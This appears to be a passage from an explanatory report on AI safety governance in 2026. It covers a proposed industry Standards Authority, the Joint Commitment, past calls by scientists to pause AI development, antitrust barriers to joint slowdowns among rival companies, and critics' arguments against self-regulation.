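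Large customers are a more promising possibility. Banks, hospitals and government departments buy AI services from the companies that would belong to the Standards Authority, and most can't judge a model's safety for themselves. If the Authority certified auditors, a bank could require a certified audit from any supplier. Fire insurers and retailers made Underwriters Laboratories' tests matter in much the same way. No certified audits exist yet, so customers must rely on the developer's own reports.

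Investors may also press AI companies on safety as the companies sell shares to the public. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which gives investors a financial reason to ask about safety. Academic gatekeepers have less influence than they once did, because a conference such as NeurIPS has no power over a company that launches a product without submitting a paper.

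### What scientists' statements changed

Eminent scientists have warned about AI several times, with mixed results. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and thousands of other people asked developers to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused. That May, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The White House commitments followed in July, but officials had summoned the companies before that statement appeared.

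Hassabis had more success in 2026. He proposed a testing body in July, and by mid-September three competing companies, including the one he runs, were working on it. The resignations and calls for a slowdown in September came too late to have started the project, though they may have sped it up. Hassabis has a Nobel Prize, but Bengio had comparable scientific standing in 2023 and no company to commit, which suggests that control of a company mattered more than scientific standing. Bengio's request was also much more demanding, because a six-month pause would have delayed every developer's main product, while a testing body need not delay anyone for long.

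Coxon was less famous than these scientists, as was Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher who voiced similar fears on 14 September. But Coxon had given up a job at a leading company, which made his warning hard to dismiss as a bid for attention. Amodei called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. Coxon and Amodei may have influenced each other, or both may have been reacting to the same hacks and rapid progress.

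The events of September also show that people will sign a safety agreement without accepting the warnings behind it. Huang and Trump both rejected the most serious warnings that month, then signed the Joint Commitment at the end of it. When a promise requires so little, people may sign it to protect the industry's reputation, please a president or avoid being the one who refused. Huang's and Trump's signatures are therefore poor evidence that scientists had persuaded them.

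### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

The biologists of 1974 could ask one another to stop certain experiments without much fear of a lawsuit, but companies that sell competing products can't, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output almost automatically. For most other agreements, including most technical standards, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to test models in the same way would probably be allowed, but an agreement among rivals not to release better models for six months would look a lot like a limit on output.

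A safety motive is a weak legal defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court replied that a group can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying that the race endangers the public would be making a very similar argument.

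Officials also have reason to distrust agreements about the pace of research, because competitors who meet to delay a dangerous product can use the same meetings to delay an expensive safety feature. In 1969, American carmakers settled a federal case that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment.

AI companies still have several lawful options. Each can slow down on its own. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company was "pacing our progress". Companies can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, because the courts protect joint appeals to the government. Public statements are riskier if they sound like an offer, such as a chief executive promising to stop if the others do.

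A standards body can get some protection under antitrust law by notifying the government of its work. Courts must then weigh the benefits of that work, and the body owes smaller damages if it loses a lawsuit. But the statute protects only the body, not the companies that take part, and the body must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body controlled by three large developers might not qualify.

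Government supervision would offer more protection from antitrust claims, since courts have often shielded the rules of financial self-regulators because a federal agency oversees them. This may be one reason Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. A private Standards Authority could probably publish tests and certify auditors without such oversight, but it would take a serious legal risk if it told its members when they could release a model. The four steps of the Joint Commitment avoid this risk because they don't limit how quickly a company may develop or release anything.

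### The argument over the Standards Authority

Supporters of an industry body think the companies have the knowledge and money that testing requires. Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be "substantial" to attract world-class staff, and few governments pay what AI companies do. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the companies already have internal safety systems and now need independent standards and audits. He prefers these to a regulator controlled by the White House. His argument has some force, because the president has called the risks a hoax and an agency that answered to him might do very little.

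Others see voluntary standards as a step towards firmer arrangements. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says it hopes to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards, but does not want to mandate requirements. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes the Joint Commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

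In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them," who takes part, and whose interests the rules protect. Gomez runs a smaller competitor and would benefit from lighter rules. But Cohere signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments, so it does not object to joint promises as such.

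Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects that the public suffers the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. In his view, only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce that harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" when more capable models will make each failure more serious. Bill Gates also considers self-regulation insufficient. In December he asked Congress to act immediately and to create a separate AI regulator.

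Gomez worries about rules that would burden small companies, and Pascal worries about rules too weak to restrain large ones. A badly designed standard could have both faults. If every developer had to produce the same lengthy report of test results, and no one outside the company checked it, a company with thousands of employees would hardly notice the cost and a start-up might struggle to pay it, but neither would have to make its models safer.

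The founders could meet much of Gomez's objection by giving smaller developers votes and applying the strictest tests only to the most capable models. To answer Pascal, they would need to publish the test results and let the Authority impose a penalty that a large company would fear. By the end of September, they had not said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules.
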